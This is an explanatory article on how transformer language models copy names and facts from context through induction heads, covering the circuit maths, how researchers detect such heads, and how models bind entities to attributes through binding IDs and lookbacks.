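# Induction heads and name-copying in transformers: when copying from context can replace memorising rare facts

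## What is the difference between copying a name and memorising it?

A transformer, the kind of neural network behind most current language models, can produce a person's name in two ways. It can copy the name, which means finding it earlier in the text and raising the probability that it comes next. It can also recall the name from its weights, the numbers that are set during training and don't change as the model reads. Copying works even for a name that never appeared in the training data, provided it appears in the text. Recall works without the name being in the text, but only if training left a usable trace of it. The model may be able to produce a famous name either way, and it is often impossible to tell from the output alone which one it used.

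### Tokens, logits and bits

A language model reads and writes tokens, units from a fixed vocabulary that are often pieces of words. A common word is usually a single token, but a rare surname usually takes several. By combining tokens, the model can write a name that never occurred in its training text. The running example is an invented bridge engineer, Marta Veldrakis, whose surname splits into the tokens Vel, dra and kis.

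The model's basic task is to predict the next token. At each position it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. Godey and Artzi (2026), in *Copy-Paste Language Models*, write the logit of a token $v$ as $z_v = w_v \cdot h_t$, where $h_t$ is the vector that the network has computed at position $t$ and $w_v$ is a vector that training has fixed for that token. A function called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities that sum to 1:

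$$p(v) = \frac{\exp(z_v)}{\sum_u \exp(z_u)}$$

If Vel and Jones have equal logits, they are equally likely to come next. Adding 3 to Vel's logit then makes Vel about 20 times as likely as Jones. Researchers say a component promotes a token when it raises that token's logit.

Training compares the prediction with the token that really came next. The loss at that position is $-\log_2 p$, where $p$ is the probability that the model gave to the correct token, and the base-2 logarithm makes the unit a bit. A probability of one half costs 1 bit, and each further halving costs 1 more. (Many papers use the natural logarithm, which changes the unit and nothing else.)

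As a made-up example, suppose a news article mentions Marta Veldrakis for the first time, and the model has not memorised her surname. After "Marta", it gives the token "Vel" a probability of 1 in 4,096, then "dra" 1 in 256 and "kis" 1 in 16. The losses are 12, 8 and 4 bits. Probabilities multiply along a sequence, so bits add, and the total loss for the surname is 24 bits. Two paragraphs later the surname appears again. A model that copies might now give the three tokens probabilities of 0.25, 0.9 and 0.98, for a total loss of about 2.2 bits. Nearly all of that loss comes from "Vel", because at that point the model still has to predict whether a surname comes next, and whose.

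Training changes the weights to lower the average loss over a very large body of text. A bit saved by copying lowers the loss exactly as much as a bit saved by recall, so the objective itself favours neither.

### What the weights hold and what the context supplies

The context is all the text before the token the model is predicting, including any document a search system has added. It changes with every use of the model, while the weights stay fixed. Following a token through the network shows how the same weights can handle a name they store nothing about.

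The model first looks up each token's embedding, a vector stored in a table in the weights. This embedding is the starting value of the residual stream, a running vector at each token's position that every layer reads from and adds to. This description comes from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), a study from the AI company Anthropic. The layers alternate between attention and feed-forward layers. Feed-forward layers transform the vector at each position separately. Attention layers are the only part of a standard transformer that moves information from one position to another. After the last layer, the model compares the finished vector with the fixed vector of every vocabulary token, and the results are the logits.

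An attention layer consists of several attention heads working side by side. Each head has its own weight matrices, and with them it computes three vectors from the residual stream at a position: a query, a key and a value. The query at the current position $t$ encodes what to search for. The key at a position $\tau$ encodes what that position offers as a match, and the value encodes what it will pass on if the match is good. The head scores each position by the inner product of key and query, applies softmax, and adds up the values in the resulting proportions:

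$$\alpha_t(\tau) = \operatorname{softmax}_{\tau \le t}\left(\frac{k_\tau \cdot q_t}{\sqrt{d}}\right), \qquad \text{output}_t = W_O \sum_{\tau \le t} \alpha_t(\tau)\, v_\tau$$

Here $d$ is the dimension of the query and key vectors, and the fixed matrix $W_O$ maps the weighted sum to a vector that the head adds to the residual stream. Suppose a head at the second "Marta" puts a weight of 0.95 on the position of the earlier "Vel". Its output then comes almost entirely from the value at that position. If that value encodes which token is there, the head can raise the logit of "Vel".

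The matrices are the same for every text, while the queries, keys and values depend on the text being read. The weights can therefore contain a procedure for copying names without containing the name it copies. They do contain something about the individual pieces "Vel", "dra" and "kis", since each has an embedding and appears in other words, but they don't contain the sequence or its connection to Marta.

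### Rare in the corpus, common on the page

Most names are rare. For *Pointer Sentinel Mixture Models*, Merity, Xiong and colleagues (2016) built a training corpus of 103 million words from Wikipedia articles. It had 267,735 different words after they discarded those that occurred fewer than three times. An older benchmark, the Penn Treebank, kept only the 10,000 most frequent words and replaced the rest with a placeholder, which removed most of the rare words, where surnames are usually found.

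Facts have the same kind of long tail, with a few appearing in a great many documents and very many appearing in hardly any. Marta's birthplace might appear in three training documents, or in none. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, measured how this affects recall. For each trivia question, they counted the training documents that mention both the subject and the answer, for instance Dante and Florence. BLOOM-176B, a large open model of that year, answered 25% of questions correctly when about 10 such documents existed and more than 55% when there were about 10,000. Models have improved a great deal since, so these percentages are out of date, but the pattern seems to remain. Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in their survey *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, still describe failures on low-frequency knowledge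 as persistent.

But a name that is rare across a corpus can be frequent within one document. An article about Marta will use her surname a dozen times. Text in general is very repetitive. Godey and Artzi report that about 60% of the tokens in FineWeb-Edu, a widely used training corpus, have already appeared in the roughly 4,000 tokens of context before them. That figure includes every repeated "the", so it overstates how much room there is for copying. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Without Copying*, used a stricter test and counted only tokens that complete a pair already present in the same context, as dra does when Vel dra appears again. In their 40 billion tokens of training text, 31.7% qualified. A procedure that matches only the one preceding token could copy at most this share correctly, because the earlier text may contain several different continuations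 of that token. Some of the pairs are also phrases like "of the", which a model can predict from its weights.

### Three cases

Whether copying can help with Marta depends on what the text already contains. There are three cases to keep apart.

In the recurring-name case, the surname has already appeared and is about to appear again. Merity and colleagues open their paper with an example in which a text introduces a new person and, two paragraphs later, the context makes the name easy to predict. All three tokens are already in the text in the right order. The model has to find and reproduce them, which requires no stored information about who Marta is.

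In the stated-fact case, an article begins "Marta Veldrakis was born in Tartu" and continues much later with "In the spring Veldrakis went back to her birthplace,". The next word should be Tartu. The model can copy it from the context, but matching the last token isn't enough to find it, because the earlier Tartu followed "in" and the new one follows a comma. If the article also gives a colleague's birthplace, the model must pick Marta's. It therefore needs a link between Marta and the facts given about her, formed as it processes the text. Researchers call this link a binding.

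In the missing-fact case, the same sentence about her birthplace appears in an article that never mentions where she was born, so there is no stated answer to copy. The article might mention Tartu as the site of one of her bridges, and a head could copy it from there, but nothing in the text marks it as her birthplace. The model can then be right, other than by luck, only if training stored the fact in its weights or somebody adds the fact to the context. The usual way to add it is retrieval, in which a search system fetches a relevant document and puts it before the question. Kandpal and colleagues found that retrieval made answers depend less on how often the training text had covered a fact, as long as the search succeeded. The search systems themselves did somewhat worse on rarer facts.

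The first mention of a surname also involves a kind of missing fact. In the example above, it added 24 bits of loss, which a perfect copying procedure would not have reduced.

The thesis is that a model with one general copying procedure can repeat names and facts from its context for any person, however obscure, without dedicating any weights to that person. For rare names and facts, it would therefore be more efficient to put the relevant text in the context and copy from it than to store each one in the weights.

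### Copying before transformers

Engineers built copying into language models by hand long before transformers existed. In 1988 Kuhn's *Speech Recognition and the Frequency of Recently Used Words* proposed adding a cache to a speech-recognition model. The cache would hold up to 200 recent words for each part of speech, and the model would average their frequencies with its fixed statistics. In a preliminary test that gave the cache a weight of 0.2, the probability of the correct word rose by an average factor of 2.3 for singular common nouns. In 1991 *A Dynamic Language Model for Speech Recognition*, by Jelinek, Merialdo and colleagues, also counted which words had followed the same two words earlier on, which is a crude form of match and copy. Perplexity, which is 2 raised to the average loss in bits per word, fell by 8% to 23%, and dictation errors fell by up to 24% in the later parts of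 longer documents, though a cache of single words reduced errors almost as well. *Pointer Networks*, by Vinyals, Fortunato and Jaitly (2015), used a neural network's attention weights directly as its output, to select an element of the input, and tested this on geometric problems rather than names. The following year, Merity and colleagues applied the idea to words in a recurrent network, which reads one word at a time and carries forward a state of fixed size. Their model computes $p(w) = g\,p_{\text{vocab}}(w) + (1-g)\,p_{\text{ptr}}(w)$. The first distribution comes from the ordinary output layer. The second comes from the pointer, and gives each word the share of attention that falls on its occurrences among the last 100 words. The gate $g$ is the attention on an extra slot, the sentinel, which is high when none of those 100 positions fits. On the Penn Treebank, perplexity dropped from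 80.6 to 70.9, a reduction of about 0.19 bits per word, while the model grew from 20 to 21 million weights. The gains were largest on rare words. For the surname Rosenthal, which occurred three times in the training text, the model relied almost wholly on the pointer, which found the name 65 words back. The pointer could also select the wrong name. In a passage where the next name was General Noriega, it selected a General Douglas from 97 words back.

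Pointers of this sort largely fell out of favour once transformers arrived, according to Godey and Artzi, who propose bringing them back. A standard transformer copies with ordinary attention heads instead of a separate copying component and an explicit gate. During training, some of these heads come to work together as an induction circuit, which finds the earlier Vel and raises the probability of dra, the token that followed it.

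## How does an induction head find and copy a token?

An induction circuit needs two attention heads in different layers, because at the start no single position holds everything that copying requires. Suppose a surname is split into the tokens Vel, dra and kis at positions 8, 9 and 10, and begins again with Vel at position 21. The model should now predict dra. The embedding of dra at position 9 doesn't show that Vel came before it. The Vel at position 8 would be easy to match with the current one, but that position can't supply dra, because each position receives information only from itself and earlier positions.

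In the first layer, a previous-token head attends from each position to the one before it. At position 9, it reads Vel from position 8 and adds to the residual stream a vector that encodes Vel as the previous token. At position 10, it does the same for dra.

In the second layer, the induction head at position 21 computes its query from the current token, Vel. Its keys come from the vectors that the previous-token head added, so each key encodes the token before that position. The query for Vel matches the key at position 9, so the head attends there and copies a value that encodes dra. Its output then raises dra's logit. If dra comes next, the same two heads repeat the process one position later. The query for dra matches the key at position 10, and the output raises kis's logit.

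After kis, the surname's last token, the circuit promotes whatever followed the surname the first time, which may be wrong. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) tracked a model's predictions on the first paragraph of a Harry Potter novel, where "Mrs Dursley" appears twice before the first "Mrs Potter". During the early stretch of training in which induction heads form, the model became worse at predicting "Potter" there. The circuit also can't start a surname by itself unless the same word preceded that surname earlier in the text, as "Marta" may have done.

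### Where to attend and what to write

Elhage and colleagues split the work of an attention head into two parts that use different weight matrices. The QK circuit (for query and key) determines where the head attends. Writing $x_t$ for the residual stream at position $t$ as the layer receives it, the score that position $t$ gives to an earlier position $\tau$ is

$$\text{score}(t,\tau) = \frac{q_t \cdot k_\tau}{\sqrt d} = \frac{x_t^\top W_{QK}\, x_\tau}{\sqrt d}, \qquad W_{QK} = W_Q^\top W_K$$

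where $W_Q$ and $W_K$ are the matrices that produce queries and keys. The OV circuit (for output and value) determines what the head writes once it attends somewhere. With $W_{OV} = W_O W_V$ and the attention weights $\alpha_t(\tau)$ as before, the head changes the logits directly by

$$\Delta z_t = W_U \sum_{\tau \le t} \alpha_t(\tau)\, W_{OV}\, x_\tau$$

where the rows of $W_U$ are the fixed vectors $w_v$ of the vocabulary tokens. For a copying head, a position that holds dra should mainly raise the logit of dra.

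The two heads of the induction circuit meet in the keys. After the first layer, the residual stream at position 9 contains the embedding of dra and also what the previous-token head has written there about Vel:

$$x_9 = e_{\text{dra}} + W_{OV}^{\text{prev}}\, e_{\text{Vel}} + \dots$$

Substituting this into the induction head's score for position 9 gives, among other terms,

$$e_{\text{Vel}}^\top \; W_{QK}^{\text{ind}}\, W_{OV}^{\text{prev}} \; e_{\text{Vel}}$$

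The Vel on the left is the current token at position 21, and the Vel on the right is the one from position 8. The product of matrices between them has to give a high number when the two tokens are the same and a low one when they differ. Elhage and colleagues call this K-composition, since the output of an earlier head goes into the keys of a later one. (In Q-composition it goes into the queries and in V-composition into the values.)

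The identity of the attended token, dra, matters to the OV circuit but hardly affects the attention score. Neither the OV circuit nor the attention calculation needs to store the pair Vel and dra, which is the main reason for comparing a copied token to a variable.

Some models get the same result by using position numbers instead of the standard circuit's shifted keys. Olsson and colleagues report evidence of this method, an example of Q-composition, in GPT-2, an older OpenAI model that adds a vector for each position's number to the residual stream. In this method, an early head at the second Vel attends to the first Vel and copies its position, 8. The induction head's query then shifts that position forward by one, so the head attends to position 9.

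### A worked example

Some invented numbers show how strong the match and the boost have to be. At position 21 the induction head can attend to 21 positions, including its own. Suppose position 9 scores 6 and the other 20 score 0. Since $e^6$ is about 403 and $e^0$ is 1, position 9 receives

$$\frac{403}{403 + 20} \approx 0.95$$

or about 95% of the attention.

Suppose also that the rest of the model gives dra a probability of 1 in 50,000, equal to chance for a vocabulary of that size, and that the head's output adds 12 to dra's logit. Adding 12 multiplies the odds by $e^{12}$, or about 163,000. The odds become roughly 3.3 to 1, a probability of about 76%, and the loss on this token falls from 15.6 bits to 0.4. A smaller boost is enough if the model has already learned something about how surnames continue. In the earlier example, dra had a probability of 1 in 256 at its first mention, and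 adding just under 8 to its logit would raise that to 90%.

In a longer text, the matching position needs a higher score to receive the same share of attention. With 2,000 other positions scoring 0, a score of 6 would receive only 17% of the attention, and the match would have to score about 10.5 to get back to 95%. The required score grows with the logarithm of the text's length, so making the text a thousand times as long raises it by about 7.

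Competing matches hurt the prediction more. If the text also mentions Velcro, and the tokenizer splits it into Vel and cro, then dra and cro have both followed Vel. Each gets about 49% of the attention and about half the boost. Because probability depends exponentially on the logits, halving the boost cuts the probability of dra from 76% to about 1%. A real model would rarely do this badly, since it has other heads and layers, and some induction heads match on more than one preceding token.

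### Why one layer isn't enough

Elhage and colleagues also trained models with a single attention layer and no feed-forward layers. Most of the heads in these models copy tokens too, but they can't use the rule described above. With only one layer, the attention score between two positions depends on the tokens there and perhaps on the distance between them. Each head therefore amounts to a fixed table of skip-trigrams, patterns of the form A … B C in which a head at B attends to an earlier A and raises the probability of C. For a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, the OV part of the table alone would have about 2.5 billion entries if written out in full, but the head stores it as a product of much smaller matrices.

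A copying head of this kind attends to earlier tokens that could plausibly come next, based on the statistics of the training text, and promotes them. One pattern Elhage and colleagues found involves names. Ralph is a single token after a space, but splits into R and alph without one, for instance after an opening quotation mark. At R, some heads attend back to the whole-word Ralph and promote alph. This works because training has put the necessary entries for Ralph in the table. Nothing in training would have led the head to connect Vel with dra in the invented surname. A head could favour rare tokens in general, but it would then promote kis and Tartu along with dra.

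Compressing the table also causes errors. A head that makes "mind" more likely in "keep … in mind" and "bay" more likely in "keep … at bay" must also make "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely. This happens because the QK part scores "keep" with "in" and "at", the OV part links "keep" to "mind" and "bay", and neither part can represent all three words together.

Olsson and colleagues explain the one-layer limit in terms of the keys. The score for position 9 has to depend on the token at position 8, while a first-layer key is computed only from the token at its own position. They tested this explanation by changing the architecture so that each head could mix neighbouring keys:

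$$k'_j = \sigma(\alpha)\, k_j + (1 - \sigma(\alpha))\, k_{j-1}$$

Here $\alpha$ is a number learned separately for each head, and $\sigma$ maps it to a value between 0 and 1. The change supplies the information about the previous token that a previous-token head normally provides. One-layer models with this change predicted later tokens in a text much better than earlier ones, as models with two or more layers do. Ordinary one-layer models showed little of this improvement.

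There is also a formal result. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*, define the task as outputting, at every position, the token that followed the most recent earlier occurrence of the current one. Let $h$ be the number of heads, $m$ the embedding dimension, $p$ the number of bits of precision and $n$ the length of the input. They prove that any one-layer transformer that solves the task must satisfy

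$$h\,m\,p = \Omega(n)$$

which means that the product has to grow at least in proportion to the length of the text.

The proof uses a communication problem. Alice has a string of $k$ bits, and Bob has a number $i$ and must find out Alice's $i$-th bit from a single message she sends him. Alice doesn't know $i$, so her message must contain at least $k$ bits. Sanford and colleagues encode this problem as an input text for the transformer. Alice's bits occupy every second position. Bob fills the positions in between with zeros, except for a question mark just before the bit he wants, and the text ends with another question mark. A model that solves the induction task must output the bit Bob wants.

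In a one-layer transformer, each head's output at the last position is a weighted average over all positions. Alice can add up the contributions of her positions and send Bob only the result, which takes roughly $m$ numbers of $p$ bits for each of the $h$ heads. Bob then adds the contributions of his positions and computes the answer. Since Alice's message must contain at least $k$ bits and the text has $2k+1$ tokens, $hmp$ has to grow with the length of the text. With two layers, a fixed number of heads and dimensions is enough, provided there are no more distinct tokens than positions. Only the precision has to grow, with the logarithm of the length.

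It is less clear how much we can conclude about actual models from this bound. For a one-layer model with 12 heads, 768 dimensions and 16-bit precision, the product of these three numbers is about 147,000. The bound rules out a small one-layer model that works for texts of any length, but not a one-layer solution for texts of 2,048 tokens, the most that the models of Elhage and colleagues read. For models of ordinary size, the better evidence is that trained one-layer models don't develop the behaviour and that mixing the keys makes up for much of the difference.

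*How Transformers Get Rich* (2024) proves that two layers with one head each can implement the basic rule without feed-forward layers. According to *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025), two layers are also enough to match on any fixed number of preceding tokens.

### Finding the circuit in a trained model

These proofs show that weights implementing the circuit exist, but not that training finds them. Elhage and colleagues looked for them in a two-layer model without feed-forward layers, trained on ordinary text. For each pair of a first-layer head $h_1$ and a second-layer head $h_2$, they measured K-composition as

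$$\frac{\lVert W_{QK}^{h_2}\, W_{OV}^{h_1} \rVert_F}{\lVert W_{QK}^{h_2} \rVert_F \; \lVert W_{OV}^{h_1} \rVert_F}$$

where $\lVert \cdot \rVert_F$, the Frobenius norm, is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The ratio is large when the keys of $h_2$ read from the directions that $h_1$ writes to. The researchers subtracted the value typical of random matrices and made the same measurement for queries and values. In the published diagram, the only substantial composition was K-composition between some of the second-layer heads and a single first-layer head, which attended mainly to the previous token.

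They later published a correction. Their software had multiplied the matrices in a different order, a shortcut that is valid for eigenvalues but not for this norm. It had accidentally measured how much a head's query draws on the directions that the first-layer head writes to, which picks out induction heads and hides other kinds of composition. The corrected diagram still shows the link to the previous-token head just as strongly. It also shows that two of the induction heads draw on another first-layer head, which attends to the last several tokens. The two-head circuit is therefore only the simplest version of what even this small model does.

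Elhage and colleagues examined eigenvalues to find out what the connection between two heads does, which composition alone does not show. A vector $v$ is an eigenvector of a matrix $M$ if $Mv = \lambda v$, and the number $\lambda$ is its eigenvalue. For the matrix that leads from the attended token to the logits, a positive eigenvalue means that some combination of tokens raises its own logits, which is roughly what copying is. For the matrix that compares the current token with the token before the attended one, a positive eigenvalue means that some combination of tokens matches itself. A random matrix would have about as many negative eigenvalues as positive ones, but all the induction heads had strongly positive eigenvalues for both matrices.

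Passing only one half of this test doesn't show that a head is an induction head. In a one-layer model, 10 of the 12 heads passed the copying half, though none of them could be an induction head. Elhage and colleagues also point out that a matrix can have only positive eigenvalues and still lower the logits of some tokens it should copy, so the test shows copying only on average.

The induction heads also behave as expected from the circuit. On the same Harry Potter paragraph, they attended to the earlier pieces of "Dursley" and "Potters" just when those pieces were about to recur. When a token has no earlier match, the heads attend to a special marker at the start of the text and add almost nothing. The sentinel slot of the 2016 pointer model similarly absorbed attention when no recent word fitted.

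A well-known paragraph is weak evidence of copying from context, because a model may have learned which tokens tend to go together. So Elhage and colleagues drew tokens at random from the vocabulary and repeated the sequence three times. The training text doesn't help a model predict such a sequence, and on the first pass the model has no earlier copy to use. In the repeats, the induction heads attended to the token that had followed the previous occurrence of the current token.

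Interventions on similar models mostly agree. In a comment published alongside Olsson and colleagues' paper, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, describes replacing the attention patterns of such heads with idealised ones and comparing the resulting loss with the loss after removing the head. Exact attention to the previous token recovered 99% of the previous-token head's contribution. For the induction head, a pattern that attends only to exact matches of one token, and otherwise to the start of the text, recovered about 65%. Including matches on two consecutive tokens recovered another 10%. Copying after an exact match of one or two tokens therefore leaves about a quarter of the induction head's contribution unexplained.

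*What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) tests what each layer contributes in a small model trained on an artificial copying task. Cutting the direct path from the first-layer heads to the output, while leaving their effect on the second layer intact, reduced accuracy only from 99.99% to 99.98%. So by the end of training, the first layer contributes through the second layer, as K-composition implies. Earlier in training, it also contributed directly, possibly through skip-trigrams.

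In the simplest setting, the whole circuit is visible in the weights. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer to look up an item's label in a list of item-label pairs. The model had two layers, one head per layer and 32 possible tokens, so they could display its weights as a complete table of scores between tokens and positions. The first layer attends to the previous position, the second matches the token the first retrieved, and the output layer produces the token the second retrieved. An even simpler version learned the task with just three adjustable numbers, one for each of these operations.

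Gonon, Cordonnier and Boumal (2026), in *Gaussian Match-and-Copy*, trained transformers on sequences of random vectors instead of tokens. The last vector in each sequence resembles an earlier one, and the model has to reproduce the vector that followed that earlier one. Because every sequence is new, there are no associations to memorise. Every model that solved the task used a previous-token head in one layer and an induction head in a later one. The researchers then froze the attention layers of a trained model and retrained only its input and output layers on images of handwritten characters. The model adapted quickly, which suggests that the heads had learned a rule that doesn't depend on what the vectors represent.

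### Scores for larger models

In large models with feed-forward layers, nobody can identify the circuit from the weights in this way. Olsson and colleagues therefore define an induction head by its behaviour on a repeated sequence of random tokens. The head must attend to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token (prefix matching), and its output must raise the logit of the token it attends to (copying).

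The prefix-matching score is the average attention that a head gives to the correct position. For a random sequence of $N$ tokens followed by one repeat, *Induction Head Origins of SLAM-ASR Speech Recognition Models* (2026) gives it as

$$PM = \frac{1}{N-1} \sum_{t=N+1}^{2N-1} \alpha_t(t-N+1)$$

With $N = 50$, the token at position 58 first occurred at position 8, so the formula takes the attention from position 58 to position 9. A head that always attended to the right position would score 1. Olsson and colleagues used 25 random tokens repeated four times, and averaged over 10 such sequences.

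The copying score is based on how much a head's output raises the logit of each token in a random sequence. It is the share of the total increase that goes to the attended token, rescaled to run from −1, when the head raises only other tokens' logits, to 1, when it raises only the attended token's. In the small attention-only models, both scores agreed well with the corresponding eigenvalue measures. In a comment published with the paper, Tom Lieberum, then a student at the University of Amsterdam, applied the same behavioural criterion to publicly available models and reported candidate heads in GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, mostly from the middle layers onwards.

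Researchers disagree about how much the copying score adds. *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) argues for using prefix matching alone, because nearly all heads copy to some degree and the copying score separates induction heads from other heads less cleanly than prefix matching does. But prefix matching leaves out copying, which is half of the definition. In *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026), a method for finding the training examples that help an induction head form worked less well when it was based only on where the head attends, not on what it writes.

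The two scores can also select different heads. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta with 1,024 heads, *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) counts a head as an induction head if it is in the top 5% on both scores. About 51 heads pass each threshold, but only 7 pass both, compared with the 2 to 3 expected if the scores were unrelated. This may be partly because the copying score measures only a head's direct effect on the logits, so it misses output that later layers process further.

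### What a high score leaves open

*Some common confusion about induction heads*, a forum post by a researcher who had worked on interpretability at Redwood Research, objects to how people use these scores. Elhage and colleagues described a mechanism in a two-layer model, whereas Olsson and colleagues defined a behaviour. A head deep in a large model may show the behaviour without using a previous-token head in the way the small model does. The post also questions the use of random tokens in testing. Random tokens have none of the regularities of ordinary language, so a head that does something more complicated on real text may just copy when tested on them.

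Olsson and colleagues' own results contain examples. In a model with 40 layers and 13 billion weights, they examined three heads that all meet their definition:

| What the head does on meaningful text | Copying score | Prefix-matching score |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats names and phrases literally | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| Attends to the matching word in another language | 0.20 | 0.85 |
| Attends to earlier lines with the same pattern | 0.69 | 0.94 |

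On a text with translations between English, French and German, the translation head attends back to the word in an earlier version whose meaning comes next, even where the word order differs. The pattern-matching head was given lines such as "January bird", each followed by a label for its type. It tended to attend to an earlier line of the same type, such as "April fish", rather than to "grey bird", which shares a word. About 65% of its attention went to correct positions. Scores on random tokens would not have revealed either ability. The head with the highest prefix-matching score also isn't the one that copies names. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) finds a related overlap in several open models, where a few heads copy both individual tokens and the meanings of whole words.

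The scores can also miss heads. In a reply to a comment, the forum post's author describes heads in the smallest version of GPT-2 that depend heavily on distant context but score low. Induction heads also have much less to do on ordinary text than in the test. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) measures how far each head departs from its predicted average behaviour. By this measure, the induction heads ranked in the bottom third of the network's heads on natural text, while four of them showed the largest increases of any head on repeated text. The paper attributes this to natural text rarely containing the repetition these heads respond to. That is hard to reconcile with the finding of Şahin and colleagues that nearly a third of tokens complete a pair already in the context, unless many of those pairs are common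 phrases for which the heads do little.

For names, the random test is closer to the real task than the objection suggests. A surname that never appeared in training is also a sequence of familiar tokens in an unfamiliar order, and a head that scores high on both measures can continue such a sequence after one earlier occurrence. The test is less informative about names that contain very rare tokens, because Olsson and colleagues left the least common tokens out of their random sequences. It also doesn't measure how much a model relies on these heads to copy names in real text, since other heads may copy them too.

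## In what sense does a copied token act as a variable?

In a computer program, a variable is a place that holds a value. The program finds it by its address, and its content can change while the address stays the same. Operations such as copying work whatever the content is, so the instruction "y = x" copies the value of x into y whether that value is the number 7 or somebody's surname. Calling a copied token a variable means claiming that a transformer has something with these three properties, built from vectors.

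### Address, content and operation in the induction circuit

In the Veldrakis example, the key at position 9, which records that Vel came just before, serves as the address. The value there, which encodes dra, is the content. The head matches the address and copies the content. If the engineer's name had been Velmora, position 9 would have held mora under nearly the same key, and the same head would have promoted mora. Induction heads also succeed on repeated random tokens, which shows that they can do this with pairs of tokens that no training text would have linked.

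A fixed table of which token follows which gives the same predictions for every text. If vet usually follows Vel in the training documents, as in Velvet, the table will keep predicting vet throughout an article about Marta Veldrakis. The induction circuit can use the same two heads for any pair of tokens, because the pair exists only in the activations, the vectors the model computes as it processes the text.

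The preceding token is a cruder address than the one a program uses for a variable. Two places in the text share an address whenever the same token precedes both, as "Vel" does in "Veldrakis" and "Velcro". Matching a literal token is also useless when the text refers back to a fact in new words.

### Two people and two jobs

Suppose a text describes two invented people with invented jobs: "Oskel works as a fogwright. Tamrin works as a saltreeve. Tamrin earns a living as a". For simplicity, this example treats each name and each job as a single token. The next token should be saltreeve, but the last token, "a", came before both jobs, so the basic induction circuit divides its attention equally between them. Matching "as a" doesn't separate them either, and "living as a" has no earlier match. The model needs an address that stands for Tamrin and leads to saltreeve, which a binding provides.

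One way to build a binding is to put the same label on both members of a pair. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, found evidence for such labels and called them binding IDs. Oskel and fogwright would both carry ID 0, while Tamrin and saltreeve would both carry ID 1. To answer a question about Tamrin, the model retrieves the job with the matching ID. Their hypothesis is that the model simply adds a vector for the ID to the vector for the word:

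$$\Gamma_E(e,k) = f_E(e) + b_E(k), \qquad \Gamma_A(a,k) = f_A(a) + b_A(k)$$

Here $e$ is the entity (Tamrin), $a$ is the attribute (saltreeve) and $k$ is the ID. The $f$ terms depend only on the word and the $b$ terms only on the ID.

If this is right, it should be possible to swap the IDs without changing the words. Feng and Steinhardt tried this on a version of Meta's LLaMA with 30 billion weights. Their texts had two people living in the capitals of two countries, for example "Alice lives in the capital city of France", and the question was which city one of them lived in. To answer, the model had to get France from the text and Paris from its weights. Feng and Steinhardt subtracted the first country's activations from the second's and averaged the result over 500 samples, which cancels out the particular countries and leaves the difference between the two IDs. They then added this difference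 to the first country's activations and subtracted it from the second's, and did the same with the names. The table gives the share of answers that still agreed with the original text.

| Intervention | Asked about the first person | Asked about the second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Swap the IDs of the countries | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Swap the IDs of the names | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Swap both | 0.97 | 0.99 |

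Swapping one set of IDs reversed the model's answers about who lived where, and swapping both sets restored the original answers. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect. In the example, swapping the IDs of the two jobs should make the model give fogwright as Tamrin's job.

The IDs also carry over between tasks, at least in part. In a version with three people, Feng and Steinhardt erased the IDs and replaced them with IDs measured on either the same task or a different one. Accuracy was 88% with IDs from the same task, 71% with IDs from a task about coloured shapes, and 47% with IDs from short biographies, where chance is 33%. They also found a question-answering task in which the model used a different mechanism. So the IDs are fairly independent of the words they label, but the model doesn't use a single system of IDs for every task.

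### Following a pointer

A label helps only if the model can get from the question to the labelled word. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) describes one mechanism for this, called a lookback. The model copies a piece of reference information to two places. One copy, the address, is stored at an earlier token alongside the payload, which is the information the model will need. The other copy, the pointer, ends up at the later token where the model needs the payload. The pointer shapes the query and the address shapes the key, so attention matches the two and copies the payload to the later token. In an induction circuit the current token serves as the pointer, whereas in a lookback the model has to construct the pointer first.

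In the models studied, the reference information is the order in which things appear. The example would take two lookbacks. The model would first use the fact that Tamrin is the second person to retrieve the label "second job", then use that label to retrieve saltreeve.

Their main experiments used Llama-3-70B-Instruct and stories in which two characters each fill a container with a drink. In one example, the first drink is beer, the second is coffee, and the correct answer is coffee. A second story reverses the order of the characters and containers and changes the drinks, so the correct answer is now the first drink, tea. The researchers replaced the vector at the last token of the original story with the corresponding vector from the second story. Doing this after layer 56 changed the answer to tea in all 80 test cases, so by then the vector contains the drink itself. Doing it between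 layers 34 and 52 changed the answer to beer, which is wrong for both stories. The transplanted vector must have encoded something like "the first drink", which the later layers looked up in the original story.

That result is hard to explain unless the model represents the address separately from the content. However, Prakash and colleagues found it in stories with only two characters, where "first" and "second" are enough to tell everything apart. *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (2026) calls reliance on order a common finding in recent work on binding.

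### One person among twenty

Finding an entry by its order works less well in longer lists. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) tested nine models, with 2 to 72 billion weights, on lists of up to 20 entries such as "Ann loves pie", and found three mechanisms working together. The positional mechanism looks up the entry at a certain position in the list, such as the second. The lexical mechanism looks up the entry that contains the word in the question, so for a question about Tamrin's job, the address is Tamrin. The reflexive mechanism uses a pointer, computed at an earlier step, to the answer itself.

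The reflexive mechanism is necessary because attention only runs from later tokens to earlier ones. Tamrin comes before saltreeve in the text, so the information stored at the name can't include his job. To answer "Who works as a saltreeve?", the model has to start from saltreeve, where information about the preceding name is available, and obtain a pointer back to Tamrin. It can't search the names for one marked with that job.

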